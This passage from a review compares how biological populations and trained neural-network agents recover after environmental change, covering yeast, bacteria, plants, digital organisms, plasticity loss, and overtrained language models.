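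Lindsey, Gallie and colleagues (2013) compared sudden with gradual exposure to an antibiotic and concluded, in *Evolutionary rescue from extinction is contingent on a lower rate*, that rescue depended on a slower change. Gorter notes in a doctoral thesis, *Evolution in changing environments* (2017), that the most abrupt change in that experiment drove most populations extinct, but that its survivors grew faster than the survivors of slower change. A study that measured only survivors could therefore make sudden change look beneficial.

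Gorter's own experiment gave a different result. She grew yeast for about 500 generations with cadmium, nickel or zinc, which are toxic at high concentrations. For each metal, six populations faced the full concentration from the start. Six others started at one-fifteenth of it, and the concentration rose in steps until it reached the full level near the end.

The table gives fitness relative to the ancestor at the full concentration, where 1 means equal to the ancestor. The last two columns give the estimated number of daily transfers, out of 75, that each group needed to make half its total gain in fitness.

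| Metal | Final fitness, gradual | Final fitness, abrupt | Transfers to half the gain, gradual | Transfers to half the gain, abrupt |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Cadmium | 2.43 | 2.42 | 43 | 2 |
| Nickel | 1.27 | 1.27 | 53 | 22 |
| Zinc | 1.10 | 1.22 | 38 | 43 |

Gradual change delayed adaptation to the full concentrations of cadmium and nickel but did not significantly affect final fitness for any of the metals. With cadmium, the same types did best at every concentration, but their advantage was small when there was little metal, so selection was weak at first. With nickel, the types that did best at low concentrations were not the best at high ones. Gorter later found that cadmium had selected mutations in the same genes under gradual and sudden change, while for nickel and zinc the genes differed between the two.

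This is consistent with Lindsey and colleagues' results, because Gorter chose metal concentrations that the yeast could survive. In a pilot test, the full dose reduced the ancestor's yield by about 90%, and she judged this to be the strongest pressure that still allowed long-term persistence. After five transfers, populations facing the full dose already yielded over 70% as much as those without metal, and they were never close to extinction. The rate of change can therefore determine whether a population survives a lethal stress while making little difference to how well it eventually adapts to a survivable one.

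Gorter's control populations give more direct evidence about the effects of a stable past. They evolved for the same 500 generations without added metal, and Gorter then had them compete against their ancestor at the full metal concentrations. Their fitness relative to the ancestor was 1.24 with cadmium, 1.03 with nickel and 1.02 with zinc. Their stable past had not made them less able to cope with sudden exposure to metal, and with cadmium they did better than the ancestor. The test measured competition over only one day, so it does not show how these populations would have fared under a lethal dose.

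### When two strains depend on each other

When conditions stay stable for a long time, bacteria can come to rely on nutrients from their surroundings, as D'Souza and Kost found with amino acids. If another organism supplies the nutrient, a shift that harms either organism threatens both.

In *Mutualism breakdown underpins evolutionary rescue in an obligate cross-feeding bacterial consortium*, Melero-Jiménez, Sorokin and colleagues (2025) tested such a partnership between two strains of *E. coli*, each engineered to lack a gene for making an amino acid that the other released. For about 80 generations, they exposed 48 paired populations to salt and another 48 to p-nitrophenol, which damages cell membranes. A self-sufficient strain did not decline toward extinction under the same conditions.

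The paired populations shrank by orders of magnitude, but 37 of the 48 recovered under salt and 41 of the 48 under p-nitrophenol. In every surviving population, only one of the two strains remained, and it could now make the amino acid it had needed from its partner. It still lacked the missing gene, but mutations, mostly in other genes involved in making amino acids, probably opened another route to the same product.

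The survivors had adapted little to the particular stress. Those from the salt treatment grew about as well with p-nitrophenol as the strains that had evolved with it, and vice versa. When the researchers supplied the missing amino acids, neither strain showed the same decline under stress. The dependence had made otherwise survivable conditions lethal, and ending it was enough to save one of the strains.

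This result suggests that populations that have lost an ability can sometimes regain it through other genes. But each strain had lost only one gene. Some of the mutators in Lenski's experiment could no longer grow on many foods, and restoring all of that growth would probably take more than one mutation.

### The same seeds in 30 climates

Most survival experiments use microbes in flasks, and in 2017 Bell considered extending their results to the field a major task. *Rapid adaptation and extinction in synchronized outdoor evolution experiments of Arabidopsis* (Wu, Bellagio and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment with thale cress, a small plant that usually completes one generation a year. The team mixed seeds from 231 natural lines in roughly equal proportions and sent the same mixture to sites in Europe, the Middle East and the United States. Researchers at each site sowed 12 separate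 trays with about 15,000 seeds each and left them outdoors without watering for up to five years.

Seven of the 43 original sites dropped out for practical reasons. At six others, all the plants died within a few months, possibly because of extreme weather. The researchers tracked evolution at the remaining 30 by sequencing more than 70,000 plant samples from the first three years.

At 24 of the 30 sites, the same genetic variants tended to become more common, or less common, across separate trays. Chance would have changed each tray differently, so this is good evidence of natural selection. Selection acted mainly on variation already present in the seeds, since a few generations leave little time for useful new mutations to arise. At eight sites, plant numbers fell and then rose, or rose between the second and third generations, which is consistent with evolutionary rescue.

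The same variant could help at one site and harm at another. Wu and colleagues estimated that a variant of the gene *CAM5*, which may be involved in responses to heat, had a 57% selective advantage in Cádiz, southern Spain, and a 47% disadvantage in Brixen im Thale, Austria. After a long period at either site, the version of the gene favored at the other would be rare.

*Evolution in Fast-Forward* (Max Planck Institute for Biology Tübingen, 2026) reports that populations at particularly hot and dry sites had largely died out within three years, despite their variation. Their genetic changes had been erratic, with populations in different trays evolving in different directions. At an average temperature of about 15 °C, a population had a better than even chance of surviving only if a model based on the other sites explained more than 15% of the variation in its first-year genetic changes.

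Wu and colleagues suggest that extreme conditions killed so many plants that selection could no longer work efficiently. The erratic changes may be partly a result of the decline, because chance has more influence on which variants remain when few plants survive.

Niek Scheepens, an evolutionary ecologist who helped set up the experiment, concluded that rapid adaptation is possible only with enough genetic diversity. That fits the theory and the results from *Pseudomonas*, but every site in the plant experiment received the same diverse mixture, so there were no uniform populations to compare. A trial with both diverse and uniform seeds at each site would show how many populations the diversity had saved.

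The experiment also cannot show the effect of a stable past, because the 231 lines came from many places and the researchers did not control their histories. It does provide evidence of a trade-off, since lines with the highest fitness in their best climate tended to lose fitness faster as temperatures moved away from that optimum. These specialists came mostly from warmer regions, and on average they did best at sites about 1.5 °C cooler than their places of origin. Wu and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the plants have not kept up with recent warming, so some specialists may already be poorly suited to their home climates.

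## Whether trained agents recover after a change

Whether a trained agent recovers after a change depends partly on whether it keeps learning. An agent with a fixed policy has to rely on behavior it already has, like the damaged robot with its archive of gaits. An agent that keeps training can also learn new behavior, provided its neural network can still learn.

### Teams with fixed policies

Li and colleagues tested fixed policies in cooperative teams on 18 tasks involving robotic hands, drones, road traffic and power grids. They trained every team without disturbances, froze its policies and then applied 13 disturbances:

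- Six distorted what agents observed. The errors were random, chosen to do the most harm at each step, or chosen by a trained adversary. Each kind affected either all agents or, at double strength, just one.
- Six distorted actions in the same pattern, by mixing a random or hostile policy into the agents' own. The other policy had a weight of 10% when it affected all agents and 20% when it affected one.
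- One changed physical properties such as mass or speed, and counted only the worst of 50 runs.

When disturbances were mild, the teams that earned the most reward in undisturbed conditions also tended to be the most robust and resilient. This link weakened as disturbances became more severe.

Robustness and resilience did not carry over well between disturbances of observations, actions and physics, or between disturbances of one agent and of the whole team. Which disturbances a team handled well depended partly on the training algorithm. MADDPG adds random noise to agents' actions throughout training, and its teams performed better with distorted actions. Teams trained with MAPPO and HAPPO performed better with faulty observations.

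Teams that were robust but not resilient had often encountered few unusual positions in training, so they failed when they started from one. Those that were resilient but not robust lacked the fine control to work during an ongoing disturbance.

It generally helped to let the critic, a network that estimates future reward, learn faster than the network that chooses actions. More exploration also generally helped MAPPO and HAPPO. Having all agents share one network often hurt, especially when they needed different strategies. GAE and PopArt, two standard techniques for processing reward estimates, often hurt too.

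The type of unit in the network also mattered. A common type, the ReLU, outputs zero whenever its weighted input is negative, and some ReLUs end up outputting zero for every input they normally receive. Li and colleagues suggest that a disturbance can suddenly switch these units on and cause errors. "Leaky" ReLUs, which let a small signal through even when their input is negative, gave better results.

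Li and colleagues found that choosing the best settings for each task raised reward without disturbances by 53% on average, robustness by 35% and resilience by 60%. They used these same scores to choose the settings, which probably inflates the gains, but the settings also improved a separate training method designed for robustness.

Robustness and resilience could keep changing after reward without disturbances leveled off, so saving the version of a team with the best combined score worked better than saving the last one. Some advantage was inevitable because the last version was among the candidates. Still, the result shows that more training in a stable environment does not always prepare agents better for a disturbance. The main experiments had no control teams trained under varied conditions, so they cannot show whether stable training caused the weaknesses.

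### How networks lose the ability to learn

Further training after a change may not help much if the network has become worse at learning. Researchers call this loss of plasticity, which is unrelated to phenotypic plasticity in biology. *AltNet* (2025) defines a network as having lost plasticity if training improves it less effectively than it would improve a newly initialized network. Forgetting is a different problem, in which a network does badly on old tasks.

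*Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) describes a network trained on thousands of tasks in a row. Each task was to tell two kinds of image apart, with 1,200 images for training and 200 for testing. The tasks did not get harder, so a decline in accuracy would mean the network was getting worse at learning. The network reached up to 88% accuracy on early tasks, but by the 2,000th it did little or no better than a linear network, which has no hidden layers.

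Researchers trained a simulated ant-like robot with eight joints using PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. The reward was mainly for moving forward. Every 2 million steps, they changed the friction between the ant's feet and the floor to a random value between 0.02 and 2, so the ant had to adjust how it walked. Standard PPO did well until the first change and then got worse and worse.

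Part of the failure came from Adam, the method that set the size of each update to the network's weights. With its usual settings, Adam can make a very large update after a sudden strong error signal. Retuning it helped a lot, but performance still fell substantially after the first two changes in friction.

Dohare and colleagues found three changes inside networks that had lost plasticity:

- **Dead units.** Training adjusts each weight according to its gradient, which measures how a small change in the weight would affect the error. If a ReLU outputs zero for every input, the gradients of its incoming weights are also zero, so it stops learning. In a test with 800 image tasks, up to 25% of units died.
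- **Growing weights.** Networks start with small random weights, which grew steadily during training. Large weights often go with slower learning.
- **Less varied features.** Many units came to provide nearly the same information, which left fewer distinct features for learning the next task.

They measured the variety of features by effective rank:

effective rank = exp(−Σ pₖ ln pₖ),

where pₖ is the relative strength of the kth independent pattern in the units' outputs, and the strengths add up to 1. Four equally strong patterns give an effective rank of 4. If one pattern has a strength of 0.97 and the other three have 0.01 each, the effective rank is only about 1.2.

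These changes may be symptoms as well as causes. According to the survey *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), it is unclear whether inactive units cause plasticity loss or only accompany it. Dohare and colleagues found that dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, made the loss worse even though all three measures were about the same with and without it, so something else must also contribute.

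*Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World* (Joudaki, Lanzillotta and colleagues, 2025) shows theoretically that ordinary training can get stuck when a network's units freeze or duplicate one another. For example, two units with identical incoming and outgoing weights receive identical updates, so they stay identical and together can compute only what one unit could.

### Replacing little-used units

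Dohare and colleagues' remedy, continual backpropagation, adds a small amount of replacement to ordinary training:

1. Score each unit by the average size of its output multiplied by the total size of its outgoing weights.
2. Select the lowest-scoring unit that has been in place for at least a set number of updates.
3. Give it new random incoming weights and set its outgoing weights to zero, so that at first it has no effect on the rest of the network.
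4. Protect it from replacement until it has had time to learn.

Replacement is rare. In one experiment, it affected a layer of 512 units about once every 200 updates.

Continual backpropagation combined with a mild penalty on large weights let the ant keep adapting to new friction with little or no loss of plasticity. A penalty alone also prevented most of the decline, but it had to be so strong that the ant never learned to walk as well as it could. In the image experiment, the network with continual backpropagation reached its best accuracy on the 5,000th task after about 10 passes through the data, while a newly initialized network needed about 125. The network trained on the earlier tasks had kept its ability to learn and also benefited from those tasks.

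The method resembles evolution within a single network because it keeps adding random variation and removing the least useful units. Like MAP-Elites, it preserves variety that ordinary selection or training would eliminate.

Another remedy is to raise the learning rate again. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) found that this can restore much of a network's early ability to learn new features. Population-based training tends to push learning rates down, so it might make agents slower to adapt later. The PBT studies described earlier did not test this.

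### Can change itself do the damage?

Most of these experiments changed the task many times, so they do not show that a stable environment causes loss of plasticity. They may instead show that repeated change gradually reduces a network's ability to learn.

In *Stagnant Neuron*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026) found this kind of damage in teams of agents. Two agents learned five simple cooperative tasks in sequence and then returned to the first. Despite ample training, they could not regain their earlier performance, and they did worse than newly initialized agents. Win rates also fell when teams of five fought a series of video-game battles with different types of unit.

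The researchers traced the problem partly to "stagnant" units, whose gradients are very small compared with their weights. Most were in the mixing network, which combines the agents' separate reward estimates into one for the team. Learning got worse when the researchers altered gradients to make more units stagnant. This is limited evidence about the original cause, because blocking updates would probably slow learning anyway.

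Whether a network recovers can depend heavily on how abruptly its task changes. Liu and Mou (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, trained a network to match images of handwritten digits to random labels, then repeatedly replaced the labels with new random ones. After 50 tasks, its accuracy on the training images had fallen from 100% to chance. When the labels instead moved 2% of the way from the old set to the new at each step, accuracy stayed nearly perfect. Moving them halfway at each step helped much less.

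Gradual change does not always prevent the loss. Dohare and colleagues tested a very small network on inputs that changed slowly, one bit at a time. Its errors eventually increased with all six types of unit they tried.

Agents can lose the ability to learn even when their environment stays the same. Dohare and colleagues also trained the ant with constant friction for 50 million steps. Under standard PPO, performance improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed. After 20 million steps, the ant was failing in every episode and could not relearn to walk efficiently. Researchers usually stop such experiments at about 3 million steps, before the collapse would appear.

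An agent's training data change even when its environment does not, because its policy changes as it learns and leads it into new situations. *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* (2026) therefore treats each round of reinforcement learning as a new task for the network. By this account, the ant with constant friction still faced repeated change, caused by its own learning.

One ant experiment kept friction constant and the other varied it, which allows a rough comparison between stable and varied training. Standard PPO failed badly in both, so constant friction was not the cause, and varying the friction did not protect the ant. Continual backpropagation worked in both. The comparison does not show which kind of training better prepares an agent for a new shift, because the two groups did not later face the same shift.

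More recent work also finds loss of plasticity in unchanging tasks. Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, trained simulated bodies to walk or run with noisy observations or actions. The loss was strongest early in training, so it did not require a long stable period. Reinitializing the networks every 200,000 steps improved results on the two harder tasks, and the improvement grew as observations became noisier. In the most difficult conditions, however, the main problem was that the agents' estimates of future reward grew uncontrollably.

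### A single shift after a stable period

Evidence about a single shift bears more directly on whether stable training makes agents fragile, and it is less discouraging. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025), a doctoral dissertation, trained agents until most had mastered a task, changed the environment once, and continued training. It compared ordinary PPO with ten versions that explored in different ways, including NoisyNets, which adds random noise to the network's weights, and RE3, which encourages agents to visit a wide range of situations.

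The table shows how many million steps agents needed after the change to reach 95% of their best performance under the new conditions.

| Change | PPO | NoisyNets | RE3 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A different key opens the door | 1.50 | 0.97 | 1.21 |
| Safe lava becomes deadly | 2.56 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Deadly lava replaces safe walls | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| A walking robot's thigh doubles in length | 3.40 | 1.69 | 4.32 |

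Agents could therefore recover from a single change, although the averages leave out runs that failed to learn either task. Agents trained with methods that added randomness or encouraged variety generally learned the original task more slowly but adapted faster after the change.

Some agents also failed to find a shorter route that opened up when deadly lava became safe. Their old route still earned the same reward, so they had little reason to explore.

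The dissertation did not compare these agents with new ones trained only on the changed task, so it does not show whether their earlier training helped or hurt. *Convergence and stability of Q-learning in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2025) includes this comparison in a smaller experiment. An agent that had already learned to reach one goal in a grid needed about 6,800 episodes to learn to reach a second, while a new agent needed about 8,600.

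Earlier training can also hurt performance after just one change. In *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, Ash and Adams (2019) trained image classifiers on half of a dataset until they stopped improving, then on all of it. They compared these classifiers with new networks trained on all the data from the start. The table shows accuracy on unseen images for one type of network.

| Dataset | New network | First trained on half |
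|---|---:|---:|
| CIFAR-10 | 78.0% | 74.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 41.4% | 35.0% |
| SVHN | 93.6% | 93.5% |

Both groups fit their training images equally well, but the networks that began with half the data generalized less well. Even a few passes through the first half did some damage, so a long stable period was not necessary. Ash and Adams largely closed the gap by shrinking all the weights and adding a little random noise before the second stage.

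Dohare and colleagues at first found the opposite effect when they added new classes of image five at a time. Up to 40 classes, the network with earlier training did better than a new one. It then fell behind, and at 100 classes its accuracy was 5% lower. They concluded that loss of plasticity builds up over many tasks and may not occur over a few. Unlike Ash and Adams, they also varied the learning rate during training and altered the images to make them more diverse, which may have reduced the early harm.

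The most direct evidence on the effect of a longer stable period comes from language models. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, took versions of a one-billion-parameter model from different points in its initial training and trained each to follow instructions. The version trained on 3 trillion tokens (pieces of text) was better before this second stage than the one trained on 2.3 trillion, but afterwards it scored up to 3% lower on a test of following instructions and did worse on several tests of general ability.

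Springer and colleagues found that longer initial training improved smaller models, but the same amount of random change to the weights then did more harm. They did not see the decline after instruction training in models with 7 billion parameters, which they tested up to 3 trillion tokens. The initial training text was also very varied, so these experiments show the effect of long training on unchanging data, but not of training in a narrow environment.

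## What fluctuating environments select for

Most of the training experiments had no control group with a history of varied environments. Biologists have more often compared populations from stable and varied environments, and what evolves depends heavily on how quickly and predictably conditions change.

### Responses to a changing environment

An annual plant might live in a place where wet and dry years are equally common and come in random order. A seed with the right traits for the year leaves three surviving offspring, and one with the wrong traits leaves 0.1 on average. The table compares four types of plant, and its last column gives the geometric mean of each type's two growth factors.

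| Type | Growth in a wet year | Growth in a dry year | Long-run growth per year |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Wet-year specialist | 3 | 0.1 | 0.55 |
| Generalist | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Diversifying bet-hedger | 1.55 | 1.55 | 1.55 |
| Plastic type with a perfect cue | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The specialist dies out even though it thrives half the time, while the generalist keeps growing without ever doing very well. Every year, a diversifying bet-hedger gives half its seeds wet-year traits and half dry-year traits. Half the seeds always have the wrong traits for that year, but no single year can wipe out the lineage. A conservative bet-hedger instead gives all its offspring the same safe traits, much like the generalist here.

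Phenotypic plasticity means that one genotype produces different traits in response to environmental cues. A plant that could sense in spring how much rain was coming would do best of all, but only if the cue were reliable. If all the plants get the same cue and a misleading cue gives them all the wrong traits, the cue must be right in more than about 81% of years for plasticity to beat diversifying bet-hedging.

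Specialists can also replace one another, as mutants suited to the new conditions take over after each change. Repeated change may therefore favor lineages that readily produce such mutants. That would be selection for evolvability, a population's capacity to produce useful heritable variation.

In *Coping with seasons*, Petak, Frati and colleagues (2023) simulated gene networks evolving in variable environments. Diversifying bet-hedgers almost always evolved first, but conservative ones, perhaps because their networks were more robust, eventually outcompeted them.

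### Why the speed of change matters

In theory, slow environmental change generally favors a mixture of specialists, while very fast change favors a single generalist type (Wang and Dai, 2019, *Evolving generalists via dynamic sculpting of rugged landscapes*). But a strategy that would win in the long run may never evolve. Sachdeva, Husain and colleagues (2019, *Tuning environmental timescales to evolve and maintain generalists*) modeled how a population of specialists could turn into generalists and found that an intermediate speed of change worked best.

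The model is based on the immune system, where antibody-producing cells mutate and compete to bind an antigen, such as a protein on a virus. Most of the successful antibodies are specialists that bind only one version of the antigen, but vaccine researchers want generalists that bind many versions of HIV.

In the simulation, about 500 antibodies face two versions of an antigen in turn. The part they bind has 19 positions, 12 of them the same in both versions. Antibodies that bind the current version multiply, and those that don't decline faster than the others multiply. Specialists might increase by 5% a generation while their own antigen is present and decrease by 10% a generation while the other is, so their numbers fall over a full cycle. Generalists bind both versions, so their numbers grow throughout. But far fewer sequences make a generalist than a specialist, so random mutation turns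 generalists into specialists more easily than the reverse.

If the antigens alternate quickly, the specialists usually die out before any evolve into generalists that can bind both versions. If the antigens alternate slowly, generalists do arise, but each antigen lasts so long that their descendants mutate back into specialists, which are just as fit until the antigen changes. At intermediate speeds, lineages have time to become generalists but not to change back.

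The range of intermediate switching speeds therefore depends on the population. The times needed to evolve generalists and to lose them are both proportional to 1/μ, where μ is the mutation rate, so a population that mutates twice as fast can handle switching twice as fast. In a small population with many possible sequences, generalists may take longer to evolve than to disappear, and no constant speed works reliably. Sachdeva and colleagues did better than any constant speed by starting slowly and making each period five-sixths as long as the one before, so that after ten switches the periods are about a sixth of their original length. The slow start lets the population survive and evolve generalists, and the later fast switching keeps them common.

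A second version of the model placed specialists and generalists on separate fitness peaks, with less fit sequences in between. Fast switching no longer killed the population but left it stuck on its original peak, because the population in effect experienced the average of the two environments. With slower switching, each change pushed the specialists toward a different peak. The population kept moving until it happened to reach a generalist peak, where further switching had little effect.

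The similarity between environments also matters. Wang and Dai simulated pairs of environments in which some of 12 sites in the genome had the same effect on fitness and the rest had opposite effects. The fittest generalists were most likely to evolve at intermediate levels of similarity. No generalist peak existed when too few sites had the same effect in both environments. When too many did, switching hardly moved the population, so it seldom found a generalist peak it could not have reached in a constant environment.

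### Six regimes for digital organisms

*Evolution takes multiple paths to evolvability when facing environmental change* (Kumawat, Lalejini and colleagues, 2024) tested how the speed and predictability of environmental change affect evolution in Avida, a virtual world where digital organisms compete for space. The world could hold 22,500 organisms, each a program of 100 instructions. Programs that perform rewarded logic tasks get more computing time, so they reproduce faster.

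The researchers created two environments, A and B. In A, performing any of three tasks doubled a program's share of computing time, and performing any of three others cut it by a fifth. In B, the rewards and penalties were the other way round. Populations descended from a program that could perform no tasks evolved for about 30,000 generations under six regimes, with 20 populations in each:

- Two constant regimes stayed in A or in B.
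- Three cyclic regimes switched between A and B about every 3, 30 or 300 generations.
- A random regime changed about every 30 generations to one of 64 combinations of rewarded and penalized tasks.

In one experiment, the mutation rate stayed at 0.001 per copied instruction, so about one offspring in ten had a mutation. At the end, Kumawat and colleagues took the most common program from each population and created its mutational neighborhood, meaning every version with one or two changed instructions. These mutants numbered more than three million in all. The table shows how many were perfectly adapted to the opposite environment.

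| Regime | Median number of mutants adapted to the other environment |
|---|---:|
| Constant A | 1 |
| Constant B | 0 |
| Switching every 300 generations | 4,556 |
| Switching every 30 generations | 45,803 |
| Random change every 30 generations | 16 |

When the environment switched every 30 generations, about 1.5% of the neighborhood suited the other environment. These populations had settled on a boundary between two kinds of specialist, where one small change could turn a program suited to A into one suited to B, and another could turn it back. Environments that changed at random did not produce this pattern, presumably because no particular alternative kept returning.

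In mutants from populations whose environment had switched every 30 or 300 generations, tasks rewarded in the same environment appeared together more often than chance would predict, and tasks rewarded in opposite environments appeared together less often.

Being close to the boundary made adaptation very fast. In populations whose environment switched every 30 generations, the successful lineage typically became fully adapted within about a third of a generation after a switch, compared with about two generations when the environment switched every 300. Such a short delay suggests that the right mutants were usually present when the environment changed, so the fast-switching populations kept a useful form of standing variation. They also adapted faster than the others when tested at other switching speeds.

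### Mutation rates and unfamiliar tasks

In another experiment, Kumawat and colleagues let the mutation rate evolve. Each program inherited its parent's rate with a random change, typically about 1%. The table gives the median rates per copied instruction at the end of the experiment.

| Starting rate | Switching every 30 generations | Constant A |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.001 | 0.00092 | 0.0000074 |
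| 0.0001 | 0.00019 | 0.000016 |

In the first row, about one offspring in 11 had a mutation under cycling, compared with about one in 1,360 in the constant environment. Cycling mostly kept the mutation rate from falling, since the final rate of 0.00092 was slightly below the starting rate. The final rates depended on the starting ones, so they may still have been changing after 30,000 generations. Mutation rates also stayed relatively high in the random regime, but they fell to very low levels when the environment switched every three generations.

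The researchers then moved evolved programs to a new environment that rewarded 127 unfamiliar tasks. The programs evolved there for another 30,000 generations, but their mutation rates could no longer change.

Past conditions made no significant difference to how many tasks the programs' descendants learned to perform if the mutation rate had been fixed, but made a large difference if it had evolved. In the evolved-rate group, descendants of programs whose environment had switched every 30 generations performed a median of 42.3 tasks, compared with 30 for descendants of the original ancestor. Descendants of programs from both constant environments gained fewer tasks than the ancestor's descendants did, as did those of programs whose environment had switched every three generations, which had a median of 17.9.

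Kumawat and colleagues used a transplant test to find out whether the mutation rates or the rest of the programs caused these differences. The differences between regimes appeared when they gave the evolved mutation rates to programs from the fixed-rate experiment, and disappeared when they reset the rate to 0.001 in programs whose rates had evolved. A closely adapted mutational neighborhood thus helps a population readapt to familiar conditions but not adapt to entirely new ones.

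This is some of the most direct evidence that a stable past can weaken a population's ability to recover through further evolution. Thousands of generations in one environment did no detectable harm to the programs' ability to learn new tasks except by lowering their mutation rate, which narrows down the cause. The experiment did not test for extinction. It also can't show whether populations from constant environments would eventually have caught up by evolving higher mutation rates, because the researchers held the rates fixed.

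The comparison with the ancestor is harder to interpret than the comparison between regimes. The ancestor could perform no tasks when it entered the new environment, while the evolved programs had a long history of performing them. In populations that started with a mutation rate of 0.001, cycling did not raise the rate above that level, so the gain from 30 tasks to 42.3 may partly reflect other improvements in the programs.

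Lenski's mutator populations seem to contradict these results, because their mutation rates rose in a constant environment. One likely reason is that a single DNA repair defect in bacteria can raise the mutation rate enormously and then spread by hitchhiking with a beneficial mutation. Such large jumps could not occur in Avida, where a program's rate was usually within a few percent of its parent's. A constant environment therefore does not necessarily lower mutation rates in living populations.

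### Why selection can make mutation too rare

Most mutations that affect fitness are harmful, so a lineage with a lower mutation rate has an immediate advantage, while the benefits of a higher rate come later and only occasionally. *Natural Selection Fails to Optimize Mutation Rates for Long-Term Adaptation* (Clune, Misevic and colleagues, 2008) measured how far this short-term advantage can push the rate below its best long-term value.

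Avida populations first evolved at 15 fixed mutation rates, from one mutation per 100,000 offspring to ten per offspring. After about 15,000 generations, fitness was highest at a rate of about 4.6 per offspring. In later runs, the rate itself could evolve. In populations that started at ten mutations per offspring, the rate fell past the best value and kept falling. In those that started at one per 1,000 offspring, the rate rose briefly but stayed more than 100 times below the best value. Both groups ended much less fit than populations fixed at the best rate.

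In direct competition, programs that never mutated, and so could never improve, beat otherwise identical programs that mutated at the best long-term rate, winning all 50 contests in fewer than 40 generations.

Clune and colleagues then built a simpler world with two alternating seasons, in which fitness depended only on how many copies of one instruction a program had. When every step toward the season's best number improved fitness, mutation rates evolved close to their best values. When programs had to pass through several less fit stages to reach that number, the rates ended up far too low. Lineages with low mutation rates have more time to spread when a population waits longer for its next beneficial mutation, and their spread makes that mutation even rarer.

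Another 250 contests, on a landscape with such a gap, supported this explanation. Lineages with the best rate, 0.24 mutations per offspring, competed against lineages with a rate of 0.06. The higher-rate lineages won 149 times and lost 24 times, and the rest of the contests were undecided after 300 generations. When the researchers placed one program with the best rate on the far side of the gap, so that its lineage did not have to wait for the right mutation, that lineage won 242 times and never lost.

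This may explain why mutation rates stayed high in Kumawat and colleagues' cyclic regime. Near a boundary between two kinds of specialist, useful mutants are only one or two mutations away, and every switch favors lineages that produce them. In a constant environment, a well-adapted population has little left to gain from mutation. When the environment switches every three generations, a mutant may not have time to spread before the next switch puts it at a disadvantage.

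But fluctuation does not always keep mutation rates high enough. Clune and colleagues also varied the rewarded tasks at several speeds in the full version of Avida, and the rates still evolved to be too low. They judged rates by long-term gains in fitness, which is a stricter test than the ability to move between two familiar environments. Kumawat and colleagues found that a rate of about 0.0018 per instruction gave the most mutants suited to the other environment, but the rate that evolved was about half that.

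### Generalists and specialists in living populations

Kumawat and colleagues chose rewards and penalties that prevented generalists from succeeding, and their programs could not detect which environment they were in. Living populations are often less restricted in these ways.

The yeast experiment in *Fluctuating selection facilitates the discovery of broadly effective but difficult to reach* followed 448 lineages for about 500 generations. Some lived with a constant dose of salt or copper, set at 0%, 40% or 80% of the amount that would kill their ancestors. Others alternated between two doses every day, or about every ten generations. The table compares lineages from all the alternating regimes with the line joining the constant 0% and 80% groups. Lineages below that line gave up some fitness in exchange for tolerating a range of doses.

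| Result | Alternating salt | Alternating copper |
|---|---:|---:|
| Below the line | 58 (55%) | 46 (52%) |
| No clear difference | 30 (29%) | 34 (39%) |
| Above the line | 17 (16%) | 8 (9%) |

Most alternating lineages were therefore mediocre generalists, but a minority did better than the specialists' results would predict, and some beat specialists in the specialists' own environments. An experiment with only a few populations could easily have missed them. Trade-offs explain only part of the alternating lineages' lower fitness, since it also appeared with copper, where adapting to a high dose did not reduce fitness without copper. Alternating lineages probably just had less time to adapt to each dose.

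The constant groups also show that the effect of a stable past depended on the new stress. Yeast that evolved without added stress became less fit than its ancestor in 80% salt, but often fitter in 80% copper. Gorter's yeast from metal-free conditions had likewise improved in cadmium.

Skoracka, Laska and colleagues (2022), in *Effective specialist or jack of all trades?*, tested wheat curl mites, a crop pest, on host plants the mites had never encountered. They kept ten lines on wheat and ten on barley, and alternated ten between the two every three generations. After 45 or 60 generations, they measured how much each line multiplied in two weeks on different plants. The table shows the growth of the alternating lines divided by that of the lines kept on one host, so a value above 1 means the alternating lines grew more.

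| Test plant | Generation | Compared with wheat lines | Compared with barley lines |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Smooth brome (unfamiliar) | 45 | 23.8 | 2.4 |
| Rye (unfamiliar) | 60 | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| Wheat | 60 | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Barley | 60 | 1.8 | 0.76 |

The alternating lines did better on both unfamiliar plants but worse on wheat, where they multiplied a little over half as much as the wheat lines, and later on barley. At generation 45 they still did about as well on barley as the barley lines, so their disadvantage there appeared only as the barley lines kept improving. The small difference between the alternating and barley lines on wheat was not statistically significant.

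The wheat lines probably did poorly on barley because they had failed to gain an ability, rather than lost one in their stable environment. At generation 45, the alternating lines multiplied about 2.9 times as much on barley as the ancestral mites had, and about twice as much as the wheat lines. These figures imply that the wheat lines did at least as well there as their ancestors.

A population can adapt to two alternating environments and still do as well in each as populations that specialize in one. In *Adaptation costs to constant and alternating polluted environments* (Dutilleul, Réale and colleagues, 2017), populations of the worm *C. elegans* lived with uranium, with salt, or with the two in alternate generations. At first, the pollutants reduced fertility by about 60%. After 18 generations, the alternating populations were at least as fertile in each pollutant as the populations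 that had lived with only that one. The worms came from a mixture of 16 wild strains, so selection had plenty of genetic variation to act on from the start.

Adapting to one pollutant did not always help worms in the other. Worms adapted to salt had fewer offspring in uranium than control worms from clean conditions did, but worms adapted to uranium reproduced earlier and grew larger in salt than the controls. The controls' total fertility in uranium was similar to that of worms that had evolved with it, so clean conditions had not left them especially vulnerable to uranium.

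### Predictable and random changes

Kumawat and colleagues found that random environmental change kept mutation rates high without making any particular alternative easier to reach. Experiments on bacteria and fruit flies also suggest that the predictability of change matters, but neither fully separates its effect from those of other factors.

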